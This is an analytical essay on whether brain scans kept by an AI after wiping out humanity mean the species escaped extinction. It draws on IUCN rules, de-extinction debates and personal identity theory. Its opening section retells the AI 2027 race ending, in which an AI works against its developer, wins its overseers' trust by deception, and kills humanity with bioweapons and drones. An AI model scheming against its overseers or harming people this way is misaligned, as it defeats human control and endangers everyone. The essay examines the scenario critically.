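# Whether an archive of scanned minds means humanity escaped extinction

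## The outcome to be classified and six test cases

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, seize effectively all power from humans. People who write about takeovers tend to distinguish two bad results, one in which humans die out and one in which they survive with no say in what happens to them. A few scenarios fit neither description well, because the humans die but the AI systems keep detailed records of their brains, which a computer might later use to bring their minds back. Anyone who estimates the probability of human extinction, or reads such an estimate, has to decide whether an outcome like that counts.

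### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such an outcome in some detail. It is a story, with dates, of how AI development might go over a few years, published in April 2025 through a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accurate prediction, though they present the story as one of many possible futures. Humans stay in charge in its "slowdown" ending and lose everything in its other ending, "race".

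The race ending begins when a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model anyway. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 the two systems build Consensus-1 to replace them both. The public takes this for a peace settlement between the two countries. For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty.

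By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in the way of Consensus-1's factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone carries them, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". In 2035, as the AI's machines spread through the solar system, the scans sit in a memory bank beside the genomes of animals and plants.

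Kokotajlo and colleagues add a footnote to the sentence about scanning: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The remark makes sense only if the robots reached nearly every brain and if having your brain scanned can be a way of not dying. The second "arguably" suggests that they had doubts. They give no motive for the scanning there, but they come closest in a later note, which describes Agent-4's goals as a jumble that includes doing impressive research and gaining knowledge. An AI with such goals might well record a species before killing it off. Whether it would, and what resources that would take, is a separate question from what to call the result if it did.

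### Scans and emulations

A brain scan here means a stored record of one person's brain structure, detailed enough to reconstruct that person's memories and character, which is far more than a hospital scan captures. No such record of a human exists. Neuroscientists make wiring maps of very small brains, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains how. The animal is dead before the mapping begins. Technicians fix its brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into slices that are often just tens of nanometers thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). A human brain mapped at about this resolution would take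 up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

This procedure destroys the brain. The robots in *AI 2027* may have a less destructive method, but the people they scan are already dead when the robots arrive, so in either case no living original exists alongside the record.

An emulation, which many writers call an upload, is a computer simulation of a particular brain, made from a scan. Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If you ask the language model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, its answer will most likely be made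 up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. So a chatbot that could imitate everyone who ever wrote anything online would still not count here as an archive of those people.

Later arguments rely heavily on the distinction between storing a scan and running one, which a fruit fly simulation shows on a small scale. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, started from what is essentially a table. It lists 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of one fruit fly and 11.75 million connections between them, with the number of synapses in each. Nothing in the table changes while it is stored on a disk. To run it, the researchers had a computer recalculate the voltage of every neuron at steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. When a neuron's voltage passes −45 millivolts,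 it fires. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, each downstream neuron receives a push of 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection, upward if the firing neuron is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. Everything the simulated brain does consists of this repeated arithmetic, and when the computer is switched off, only the table remains.

Inside a simulated body, the network guided the fly to 95% of 32 odor sources, and the figure fell to 18% when the researchers shuffled which neuron connects to which. The result also depended partly on two rules that they wrote by hand. One fed smells and looming objects into the sensory neurons, and the other turned the network's signals to approach or avoid into steps and turns. A pathway that triggers the fly's escape jump stayed inactive until Minnick and colleagues added an electrical connection that the connectome does not record.

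As of 2026, complete brain maps have reached roughly the scale of insects. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September, announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system and called it the largest brain map to date. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite about one cubic millimeter of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Computing power is further along than scanning. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to run a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain. However, they derived its wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, and their software can regenerate individual synapses from a random-number generator to save computer memory, so the model doesn't contain any real person's synapses and therefore can't contain that person's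 memories. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. In the race ending, a superintelligence has the technology by 2030.

### Two assumptions

Everything that follows rests on two assumptions, and both are generous to the archive.

One is that the scans are accurate. Each contains whatever it takes to reconstruct the person's memories and character, and nothing essential decayed between death and scanning. Present-day maps fall well short of this. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a neuroscientist's response to a fad for connecting the new fly map to video games, explains that a connectome leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Flies are also an easy case, because their brains are much alike and the wiring accounts for most of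 what they do. Learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex, and a person's memories presumably lie in details that vary between individuals and are hard to record. An accurate scan may still be possible, but nobody has come near making one.

The other assumption is that a running emulation is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. The engineering literature is of little help here. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report. Mineault denies that the virtual flies are conscious and adds that "we have not uploaded flies", but these are crude models of an insect, and the denial leaves open whether a complete emulation of a human would be conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether any computer program could have experiences.

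If either assumption is false, the answers about emulated people no longer apply. If the scans are inaccurate, running one would produce at best someone who resembles the dead person, and the archive would be a collection of anatomical specimens. If the scans are accurate but emulations aren't conscious, a million running emulations would include no one who could be free or captive. The outcome would then have to be classified almost entirely by the number of living humans.

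### Facts to establish before classifying

We need to know six things about an outcome like the race ending before we choose a word for it, and *AI 2027* specifies only some of them.

The most basic fact about the outcome is the number of living humans left, which in the race ending is apparently zero. There are bioengineered human-like creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, who sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything the AI does. Whether they could count as human is a question for the test of species extinction.

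The scenario gives no figure for the number of people in the archive, though the footnote about "only a few" deaths implies almost everybody. The number matters because anyone whose brain the robots never reached is dead on any view, and if the archive held eight thousand people, that would be nearly all of humanity.

Running time is the hardest of the six to determine from the text. "Study" might mean examining the scans as data, in which case no one ever wakes up, or it might equally mean running them to see what they do. The scenario therefore allows anything from no running time to a good deal of it.

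It is clearer that Consensus-1 controls the hardware. Whoever runs the computer can pause, copy, alter or delete an emulation, which is more control than a jailer has over a prisoner.

No one in the race ending consented to being scanned. A scan doesn't show whether the person consented, so the file could be identical for a patient who signed up on their deathbed and for a victim of a bioweapon. But consent does affect whether the archive looks like a rescue or like something else the killer took from its victims.

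Finally, the scanned people might be revived. Revival means running a scan as an emulation, or building a new body from it, so that someone with the scanned person's mind lives on. The phrase "study or revival" leaves this possible, but when the story stops in 2035 there is no sign that the AI has revived anyone. Outside help is also unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within fifty million light years, so for a very long time the AI alone would decide whether to revive anyone.

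### The six cases

Varying these facts gives the six cases below. In all of them the AI took the scans without anyone's consent.

| Case | Living humans | Scans or emulations | Running time | Who controls the hardware | Prospect of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | None | 8 billion scans | None, ever | The AI | None |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | None | 8 billion scans | None so far | The AI | Some |
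| 3. One hour per century | None | 8 billion scans | One hour per scan per century, for the AI's purposes | The AI | Only those hours |
| 4. A million under AI control | None | 1 million emulations | Continuous | The AI | Already running |
| 5. A million governing themselves | None | 1 million emulations | Continuous | The emulations | Already running |
| 6. Archive and captives | 10,000, in captivity | 8 billion scans | None, ever | The AI | None |

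Several of the cases differ from one another in a single respect. The sealed archive and the archive with a chance of revival contain identical files, so any reason to classify them differently must lie in what may happen later. The same million distinct people live the same number of hours in cases 4 and 5, but the cases differ in who can switch them off. In case 5 the people also control the power supply and the repairs, because otherwise their self-government would last only as long as someone else allowed it. Any other scans that exist in either case play no part in it. Case 6 is the sealed archive plus ten thousand living people, and the AI decides where those people live and whether they have children.

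Each emulation runs for one hour per century, so at the speed of a living brain it takes 2,400 years to accumulate a day of experience. The AI saves the emulation's state at the end of each hour and resumes from there the next time, so the person remembers the previous session. The case allows the AI either to stagger the sessions or to run everyone at once. A century has about 876,600 hours, so if the sessions are staggered evenly, about 9,100 of the eight billion emulations are running at any given moment. If everyone runs at once, the whole archive is idle except for one hour every hundred years.

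The race ending of *AI 2027* comes closest to the archive with a chance of revival. If "study" involves running the scans, the ending is also close to the hour-per-century case.

### Three words and an order of tests

Three words compete for outcomes of this kind, and the text of the race ending offers some support to each.

Species extinction is the state in which no living member of the human species remains. The story appears to end in that state. Its closing words are that the glorious future of Earth's civilization goes ahead "but not with us", and it describes the genomes and scans as the "sole surviving artifacts" of an earlier era, which suggests that the people themselves are gone.

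Disempowerment is the state in which humans still exist but have lost control over their own future. Kokotajlo and colleagues put that loss at the end of 2027, which they call probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. On that chronology, humanity lost control about two and a half years before the killing, while everyone was alive and most people were delighted with how things were going. The term could also apply after the killing if the people in the archive still exist in some form, since it is hard to imagine anyone with less power.

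The footnote supports classifying the outcome as survival. A reader who thinks that a person continues wherever their memories and character continue may conclude that several billion people still exist in storage. If a person is instead a living organism, those people are dead and the archive only holds records of them.

Part of the disagreement arises because the words apply to different things. Extinction happens to a species, survival concerns individual people, and disempowerment concerns who is in control. A species could conceivably be extinct while some of its former members survive. Arguing over which word is right before separating these questions mostly causes confusion.

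It makes sense to take the tests in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Whether the species is extinct comes first because it depends mainly on counting living humans and hardly at all on one's beliefs about minds and computers. The second test is whether the scanned people survived, that is, whether an emulation of someone would be that person or a new person with the same memories. That still leaves open the third test, whether anyone is alive now. Here the difference between a stored scan and a running one matters, and a scan that runs for an hour per century is hard to classify. The question of who holds control comes last because only an existing person can have or lose control.

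The last question is whether humanity has lost its future. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or most of the value of its future, with or without extinction. To decide whether one has happened, we need to know who is left, what they can do and whether they count as humanity's heirs. The number of living humans does not necessarily settle the answer. That number is ten thousand in the case of the archive and captives, and zero in the case of the million who govern themselves.

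## Testing whether the human species is extinct

Conservationists have written rules for deciding whether a species has died out. The rules essentially require counting living members, which quickly settles most of the six cases. The hard part is deciding what counts as a living member. Biologists have already had to consider this for seed banks and frozen embryos, and much of what they concluded applies to brain scans.

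### The Red List definitions

The best-known rules for declaring a species extinct are those of the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) register of how close each species is to dying out. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026) reports that more than a hundred countries publish their own lists, often using the same criteria. In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) classes a species as Extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Usually nobody sees the last individual die, so assessors presume extinction once exhaustive surveys of the known and likely habitat have found no individuals. A species is Extinct in the Wild when its only known survivors are captive or cultivated, or have settled far outside its former range.

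For mathematical models of extinction risk, IUCN defines extinction as a population size of zero, counting every individual, mature or not. Modelers may set the threshold slightly higher when their predictions for tiny populations are unreliable. For instance, a model that tracks only females might treat the population as extinct when one female remains. The higher threshold is a precaution against model error, and a real last female would still be a member of her species.

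IUCN's definition of Extinct would work for any animal, although IUCN expressly leaves humans out of the scheme, so no assessor would apply it to an AI takeover. The race ending of *AI 2027* clearly meets the definition, because drones track down the people in bunkers and on submarines, which amounts to an exhaustive survey for survivors.

The human species would not be extinct if even one human were still alive. Martha, the last passenger pigeon, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, as Odenbaugh, Slater and Lean (2023) recount in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*. The species existed until that day, although one pigeon could never have rebuilt it. The philosopher Julien Delord describes a "functional" sense of extinction, in which a species still has living members but they can't carry on its line. That fairly describes a species with no prospects, but Martha was still alive, so a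 count of living members has to include her.

### Stored seeds, embryos and cells

Plants are harder to classify because they can survive as seeds. Until a few years ago, the Red List treated seeds inconsistently, as Dalrymple and Abeli (2019) complained in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List*. A species that survived only in botanic gardens was listed as Extinct in the Wild, but one that survived only as seeds in a seed bank was listed as Extinct. Yet assessors counted seeds in the soil as immature individuals, which could keep a species off the extinct list even after every grown plant had died.

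Dalrymple and Abeli found eight species listed as globally Extinct even though collections held them. Past experience suggested that these listings were a mistake. Botanists considered the grass *Bromus bromoideus* extinct from around 1930 and had almost forgotten it when someone found stored seeds by chance and grew them. *Diplotaxis siettiana* was officially declared extinct in 1998, although a college in Madrid held its seeds. Conservationists used them to reintroduce the plant, which is now listed as Critically Endangered.

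The IUCN has since adopted a rule much like the one Dalrymple and Abeli proposed. A plant or fungus that survives only as viable seeds or spores can now count as Extinct in the Wild if the storage is adequate and effective methods exist for growing the seeds into reproducing plants and restoring the species to its habitat.

The rule covers only plants and fungi. For animals, the most careful recent discussion is *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, by the biologists Davinack and Daniels (2026). They regard extinction as the end of a lineage, meaning a population continuous through time by descent. They see frozen embryos as the strongest case for continuity, because an embryo is a stage of development that the old population produced, so thawing one and bringing it to term is a sort of delayed reproduction. A viable cell from the last living animal also has a direct biological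 link to the population, though someone has to clone it. By contrast, an animal made from a genome synthesized from a recorded sequence is newly assembled from information, however accurate the sequence. Davinack and Daniels admit that the boundary between survival and extinction is hard to draw where viable cells or embryos remain.

The bucardo, a subspecies of ibex, shows how hard it can be to draw the line between extinct and surviving. After it died out, scientists cloned one from preserved cells. The calf was born in 2003 and soon died of a lung deformity. If the calf was a bucardo, the subspecies had a living member again until the calf died, and then went extinct a second time.

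It seems reasonable to count a dormant organism that can still develop as alive, to treat frozen cells as a borderline case, and to exclude anything that is only information. None of the six cases includes embryos or cells. Fertility clinics keep frozen human embryos, and if the AI in the race ending had maintained the freezers, one could dispute the claim that no living human remained. But the story mentions only genomes and brain scans in a "memory bank", which sounds like data.

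### Whether a species can come back

If the archive has a chance of revival, the AI might one day build new human bodies. We could then conclude that the human species had returned, that it had never been extinct, or that the new people belonged to a new species.

One argument rules out the return of an extinct species. Odenbaugh and colleagues take it from the philosopher Alastair Gunn, who considers the claim that a class with no members can never have any again, and that this is what "extinct" means. If so, de-extinction (bringing back lost species) is impossible by definition. Odenbaugh and colleagues think this is too quick. They quote a dictionary of ecology that defines a species as extinct if it has no living member at present, which allows for a later return. They reject that definition too, because it would make a plant extinct whenever all its members were dormant. Researchers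 have grown fertile plants from fruit tissue that lay in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. Odenbaugh and colleagues prefer to date extinction from the death of the last member, and they say that if a species does come back, we were wrong to think it was extinct.

If a species that might return doesn't count as extinct, nobody could ever declare a species extinct. Odenbaugh and colleagues answer that DNA becomes unreadable after about 1.5 million years, so we can at least declare the older extinctions. This works for fossils but not for digital files, because an AI can keep copying a genome to fresh storage, and humanity would then escape extinction for as long as somebody maintained the disks. It is simpler to amend the dictionary definition so that a species is extinct while it has no living members, active or dormant, even if that might later change. By this definition, if the archived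 humans have a chance of revival, humanity is still extinct now, whatever the AI does later.

Whether rebuilt people would belong to the old species depends on what a species is. Species may be kinds, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, whatever its location or origin, and likewise anything with the right human properties would be human, even if no humans had existed for ten thousand years. Many philosophers of biology, following David Hull, think instead that a species is a historical individual. It begins and ends at particular times, lives in particular places, and has members related by descent. On this view, an exact double of a tiger that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger, because it would not share the ancestry of tigers.

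On the historical view, one can argue that no species ever returns from extinction. A species can evolve only if its members inherit traits, which requires a causal connection between generations, so all members of a species must be causally connected. Members that appeared after a gap would have no such connection to the earlier ones and couldn't belong to the same species. Odenbaugh and colleagues reply that the connection would still exist. A baby conceived through in vitro fertilization is human even though technicians carried out part of the usual process, and technicians could likewise connect a cloned mammoth to the mammoths of the ice age.

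This reply is convincing when part of the old organism goes into the new one, but less so when only a file is passed on. A causal chain would certainly run from the last humans to a recorded sequence, and from there to synthetic DNA and new bodies, but one also runs from a dead man to his portrait, which is not his descendant. Experts disagree about which causal chains count as descent. Odenbaugh and colleagues are willing to count genetic engineering, while Davinack and Daniels require viable biological material.

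Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, consider whether de-extinction brings a species back. One answer, consistent with extinction being final, is that the new animals are copies belonging to a different species. Another is that extinction can be reversed and the species has literally come back, which suits "phenetic" species concepts, those that group organisms by overall similarity. A third is that the animals belong to the old species but the species remains extinct, though none of the species concepts that Siipi and Finkelman examine supports this. No answer is compatible with every concept of species and extinction, so people may agree on all the facts about a revived humanity and still disagree about whether the species has come back.

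The dispute over the "dire wolf" is a recent example. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had revived the dire wolf, a large predator that died out near the end of the last ice age. According to Davinack and Daniels, the company compared ancient dire wolf DNA with the genomes of living canids, made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used the edited cells to produce cloned pups in surrogate mothers. The dire wolf and grey wolf lineages separated about 5.7 million years ago. Davinack and Daniels argue that the pups are engineered members of the grey wolf lineage, and that calling them dire wolves confuses a reconstructed bit of genome with a lineage.

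Colossal could best defend its dire wolf claim with a concept of species based on similarity, but even that doesn't help much, because 20 edits leave nearly all of the grey wolf genome unchanged. The case for rebuilt humans would be much stronger if the AI started from complete and accurate human genomes. Someone could dismiss Colossal's claim and still accept that such people would be human.

### A brain scan compared with a frozen embryo

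By biological standards, a brain scan is further from being a member of the species than anything discussed so far. A frozen embryo is a human organism at an early stage. A frozen cell contains a whole genome and the machinery to use it, and even a genome sequence on a disk contains instructions for building a human body. A brain scan records a mind and need not include any DNA. Scans of identical twins would differ in everything the twins had learned separately, even though their genomes are nearly the same.

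To produce a living human from a scan, the AI would have to find a genome elsewhere, and the body would develop from that genome rather than from the scan. Putting the scanned mind into a robot would not create a human organism, and a body grown from a human embryo would be a human organism even without the scanned mind.

An AI that cared only about the survival of *Homo sapiens* would do better to save one fertility clinic than eight billion scanned minds. The clinic's frozen embryos could restore the species, although they would not bring back anyone who had ever lived. The scans might bring back the people scanned, if an emulation really is the person, but the species would remain extinct.

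Running the scans doesn't change this. An emulation has no cells and no biological parents, so on the historical view it is outside the human line of descent. On a view based on similarity, it has a human mind but none of the bodily features a taxonomist would use to identify a human. The emulated people might well object that they are human, and they could be right in one ordinary sense, that of having a human mind and a human past. But species extinction depends on a narrower sense of "human", which excludes emulations however many there are.

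### Two definitions from Hilary Greaves

That result may seem to miss the point, perhaps because we don't usually worry about extinction out of concern for taxonomy. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) begins with Candidate Definition 1.1, which equates an existential catastrophe with "the extinction of the human species". This definition is as narrow as the Red List's, and she then abandons it.

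Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction need not be a catastrophe. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and it would be odd to call that a catastrophe if we lasted as long as physics allows. Dying out early would be bad. Second, if our descendants evolved so far that biologists gave them a new species name, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing need have gone wrong. Greaves extends this to replacement by genetically enhanced "posthumans", artificial intelligence or a competing species. From an impartial point of view, none of these need be a catastrophe as long as the newcomers share what makes humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and an especially high degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly).

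Greaves then makes two smaller corrections to the definition. It shouldn't require anyone to stay on Earth, since a thriving settlement on another planet would do just as well, and it shouldn't count unrelated aliens, because their survival wouldn't make our loss any smaller. Her Candidate Definition 1.2 is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Because some catastrophes leave people alive but ruin their future, she goes on to definitions based on value and potential.

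We can call 1.1 the strict definition and 1.2 the loose one. In the loose definition, "life" has to include software, because Greaves lists artificial intelligence among the possible successors. If emulations are conscious, as assumed here, a running emulation of an ordinary person meets this definition, because it is intelligent and sentient and originated on Earth. An AI that has experiences would also qualify, even if it had just killed every human.

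In the race ending, the answer therefore depends on whether Consensus-1 is sentient. If it is, then in 2035 intelligent, sentient life from Earth is spreading through the solar system, and the archive makes no difference, because this would be true even if the robots had never scanned the victims' brains. If Consensus-1 has no experiences, the archive might matter, and so might the creatures Consensus-1 breeds.

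### The creatures in the race ending

*AI 2027* only briefly describes the bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They exist because their excited approval satisfies some of the drives that Consensus-1 inherited from Agent-4. The story evidently doesn't treat them as surviving humans, since it counts only the stored genomes and scans as left over from the human era.

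The corgi comparison is less decisive than it looks. Corgis descend from wolves without a break, and many zoologists put dogs and wolves in one species. If the creatures descend from humans and could still have children with one, a definition based on interbreeding would make them human. Conservationists, however, don't count domestic animals as survivors of a wild population. The IUCN leaves domesticated forms off its Red List, and where a species has both wild and domestic members, it assesses only the wild ones. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, has counted as extinct since the last known one died in Poland in 1627, even though cattle survive. By the same standard, humans could be extinct even if a domesticated variety descended from them were still alive.

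Whether the human species is extinct depends largely on how the AI made the creatures, which the story leaves open. If it edited living human cells, the creatures would be engineered members of the human lineage, by the same reasoning that Colossal's pups are grey wolves. It would then be harder to call the species extinct, though heavy enough editing might still produce a new species. If the AI built the creatures from genome files after the last human had died, they would be new organisms assembled from information. The most natural reading is that the human species is extinct and the creatures are something else, but that relies on a guess about how the AI made them.

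They have a better claim under the loose definition. They come from Earth, and their excitement suggests that they have feelings. We don't know how intelligent they are. If they kept most of a human's intelligence, then intelligent, sentient life has survived, in beings bred to applaud. Greaves goes further in a footnote, writing that even a takeover by an AI without experiences need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI goes on to create many beings whose lives go well. Whether contented flatterers would meet that condition depends on what makes a life go well. Meeting the loose definition shows only that beings of the right general type exist.

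### Results for the six cases

The table shows the answers under both definitions for the six cases, assuming the AI is not sentient. If it is sentient, every answer in the last column becomes "no".

| Case | Is the human species extinct? | Has intelligent, sentient life from Earth ended? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | Yes | Yes, unless a stored scan counts as alive |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | Yes | The same as case 1, until the AI revives someone |
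| 3. One hour per century | Yes | Depends on whether people who run so rarely count as alive |
| 4. A million under AI control | Yes | No |
| 5. A million governing themselves | Yes | No |
| 6. Archive and captives | No, but Extinct in the Wild | No |

Under the strict definition, the species is extinct in every case except the one with captives, where ten thousand people still have living bodies. The eight billion scans stored alongside them are irrelevant. The species is extinct even where a million emulated people run their own affairs. That may seem harsh, but it is the kind of extinction Greaves found unalarming when descendants had evolved into something new. Whether anything terrible has happened to the million emulated people is a separate question.

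The captives are Extinct in the Wild by the plain wording of the Red List. Even without fences they might not count as wild, because IUCN excludes any population that would die out within ten years if intensive management, such as supplying most of its food, stopped. Species in this position are not secure. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) traced 95 species that had survived only in human care at some time since 1950. By 2022, 12 had wild populations again, 11 had died out, and 72 were still in care.

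Ten thousand people are a better start than most of those species had. Half of the captive animal populations for which Smith and colleagues could find figures numbered fewer than 500. To preserve genetic diversity, conservationists look for an "effective" population of at least 500 and preferably 1,000. The effective population is roughly the number of individuals who contribute to the next generation, and in threatened animals under human care it averages about 26% of the headcount. At that ratio, the captives would have an effective population of 2,600. Genetic diversity is therefore a smaller problem for them than the AI's control over whether they reproduce. If the AI forbids them to have children, the species is functionally extinct in Delord's sense from that day, and extinct in the ordinary sense when the last captive dies, perhaps a century later.

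### Using both definitions at once

The most common mistake in arguments about such outcomes is to judge the archive by the strict definition and the AI by the loose one. For example, someone might argue that humans are extinct because a scan is a file and no file belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but that there is no need to grieve because the AI is humanity's child and will carry our civilization to the stars.

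Both halves of the cheerful argument sound plausible, but the standard that excludes the archive is different from the one that admits the AI. If only members of *Homo sapiens* count, the scans fail, but so does the AI, which has never had a human body or a human parent. If it is enough to be intelligent, sentient and from Earth, the AI may pass, but then so does any running emulation of a human being.

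Someone who uses the loose definition throughout can prefer the AI to the sealed archive without making this mistake. The AI is running and may be having experiences, while the scans are not running and have none. This difference gives no reason to rank the AI above a million emulations that run continuously.

The opposite mistake is to say that humanity survives in the archive because all the minds are there, while dismissing the bred creatures because they aren't proper members of the species. The creatures at least have bodies and possibly human ancestry, whereas the scans have no bodies and, by this test, aren't alive. Specifying what has died out removes most of the confusion. When a million emulated people govern themselves, the human species is extinct even though intelligent, sentient life from Earth is not.

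## Testing whether scanned people survive as emulations

We can know that *Homo sapiens* is extinct without knowing whether any people survived. Many readers will find it more natural to say that humanity ends only when every human person has ceased to exist.

In ordinary history we can tell whether humanity survives without asking whether any individual does. Everyone alive in 1850 is dead, but humanity carried on because other people had been born. In the first five cases no more humans are born, and the only humans who might have survived are those who were scanned. Whether any of them survived the killing therefore depends on whether an emulation of someone is that person.

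For this test, we assume that the AI runs an accurate scan as an emulation and that the emulation is conscious. We set aside whether anyone exists while the file is idle. The remaining question is about identity in the strict or "numerical" sense. Two new coins from the same mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Likewise, an emulation may be exactly like a woman who has died, and we want to know whether she and the emulation are one person or two.

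### Ruth and her two emulations

Suppose a teacher named Ruth dies in the attack of 2030. A few hours later a robot scans her brain, which destroys it. In 2040 the AI runs the scan, and a woman wakes in a simulated room with Ruth's memories, her temper and her worries about her son. She believes she is Ruth. A month later the AI starts a second emulation from the same file on another machine. The second woman also wakes with Ruth's memories, but she knows nothing of the first woman's month in the simulation.

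Philosophers disagree about whether the first emulation is Ruth. Some of their theories imply that the answer changes when the second emulation wakes.

### The biological view

On the biological view, a person is a living organism and ends when that organism dies. On this view, Ruth ended when she died in 2030, and running a file ten years later doesn't bring her back.

Eric Olson, the best-known defender of this view, argues roughly as follows. Wherever Ruth sat, a human animal sat too. It had her brain, and it seems to have thought her thoughts. If Ruth was something other than the animal, two beings were thinking her thoughts, and she could not tell which one she was. It is simpler to suppose that she was the animal. An animal continues to exist through breathing, digestion and other life processes, and its existence depends little on memory, which is why Ruth could once have been a fetus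 with no memories.

Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, doubts that uploading could move a human being into a computer merely by transferring information. If you scan a letter and print it in another city, the original letter stays on your desk. Uploading may well create someone, and Olson allows that this someone could be "psychologically human, but not biologically".

The usual objection to the biological view is a thought experiment in which surgeons move Ruth's living cerebrum, the part of the brain that holds her memories and does her thinking, into another woman's empty skull. The patient who wakes up remembers Ruth's life and asks for Ruth's son, and most people who hear the story think she is Ruth. On the biological view, Ruth is the breathing, mindless body on the other operating table. Olson accepts this consequence, but many philosophers reject the view because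 of it.

The transplant objection gives only limited support to the idea that people in the archive survive, because the surgeons move a living piece of Ruth, while the robots keep only a record of her. Someone could reject the biological view because of the transplant case and still think that Ruth died in 2030. Olson also asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us anywhere, so someone who is sure that Ruth is dead could still think her emulation has some value for her.

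### The psychological view and the right kind of cause

On the psychological view, a person continues wherever their memories, character and intentions continue through a suitable cause. Your mental life today resembles yesterday's and was caused by it. An emulation's mental life would be related to the dead person's in much the same way.

Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of the later debate, made this more exact. A direct psychological connection holds when, for example, someone remembers an experience that an earlier person had, or carries out an intention that the earlier person formed. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Ruth at forty had few direct connections to Ruth at four, but each day of her life was strongly connected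 to the next. These overlapping chains make up psychological continuity, so Ruth at forty was psychologically continuous with Ruth at four. On this account, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched, meaning no second person is also continuous with the earlier one.

The first emulation easily passes the test of continuity, because she remembers the last hours the brain recorded about as well as you remember this morning.

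Whether she passes the test of cause depends on how strict the test is. Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological view. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which is the continued existence of the brain, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest version accepts any cause at all. A scan fails only the narrow version. Parfit saw little reason to insist on the normal cause. If artificial eyes gave a blind man reliable visual experiences of what was in front of him, we would hardly object that the experiences had an abnormal cause.

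Sydney Shoemaker supported a generous reading of survival with a story about a society exposed to dangerous radiation. Every few years, each citizen goes to a hospital, where a machine transfers the complete state of their brain to the blank brain of a cloned body, and the staff incinerate the old body. The citizens regard this as routine medical treatment. They make plans for after the transfer, and they reward and punish the person who leaves the hospital for what the person who entered it did. Shoemaker thought they could be right, because he was a functionalist. He defined mental states by their causes and effects, and the transfer preserves those causal relations.

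Some causal link seems necessary. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same kinds of experience. If you killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, so being exactly alike isn't enough for survival. Unlike the twin, an emulation of Ruth has her memories because Ruth had them. The AI could weaken this link by rewriting parts of the file before running it, since any belief it inserted would not come from Ruth.

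Weber takes a position between the generous and strict readings in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, arguing that one can rationally believe that people survive some kinds of uploading, such as gradual replacement of the brain, without believing that they survive scanning and copying. One reason to distinguish the two is that in gradual replacement a working mind causes its own next state at every step, whereas scanning interrupts this process and produces a description of the mind. The archive contains only scans, so the selective optimist gives the same answer about Ruth as the pessimist.

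### A continuing brain or a continuing stream

Peter Unger held that a person survives as long as something physical continuously sustains her core psychology, by which he meant the basic capacities to have experiences, to reason and to form simple intentions. Almost all people share these capacities, and they do not include particular memories, so Ruth would have survived total amnesia. The file keeps everything distinctive about her, but for ten years nothing sustained any capacity for thought, and the brain that used to do so is gone, so by Unger's standard she died. One may object that this standard oddly gives no weight to anything that made Ruth different from her neighbors.

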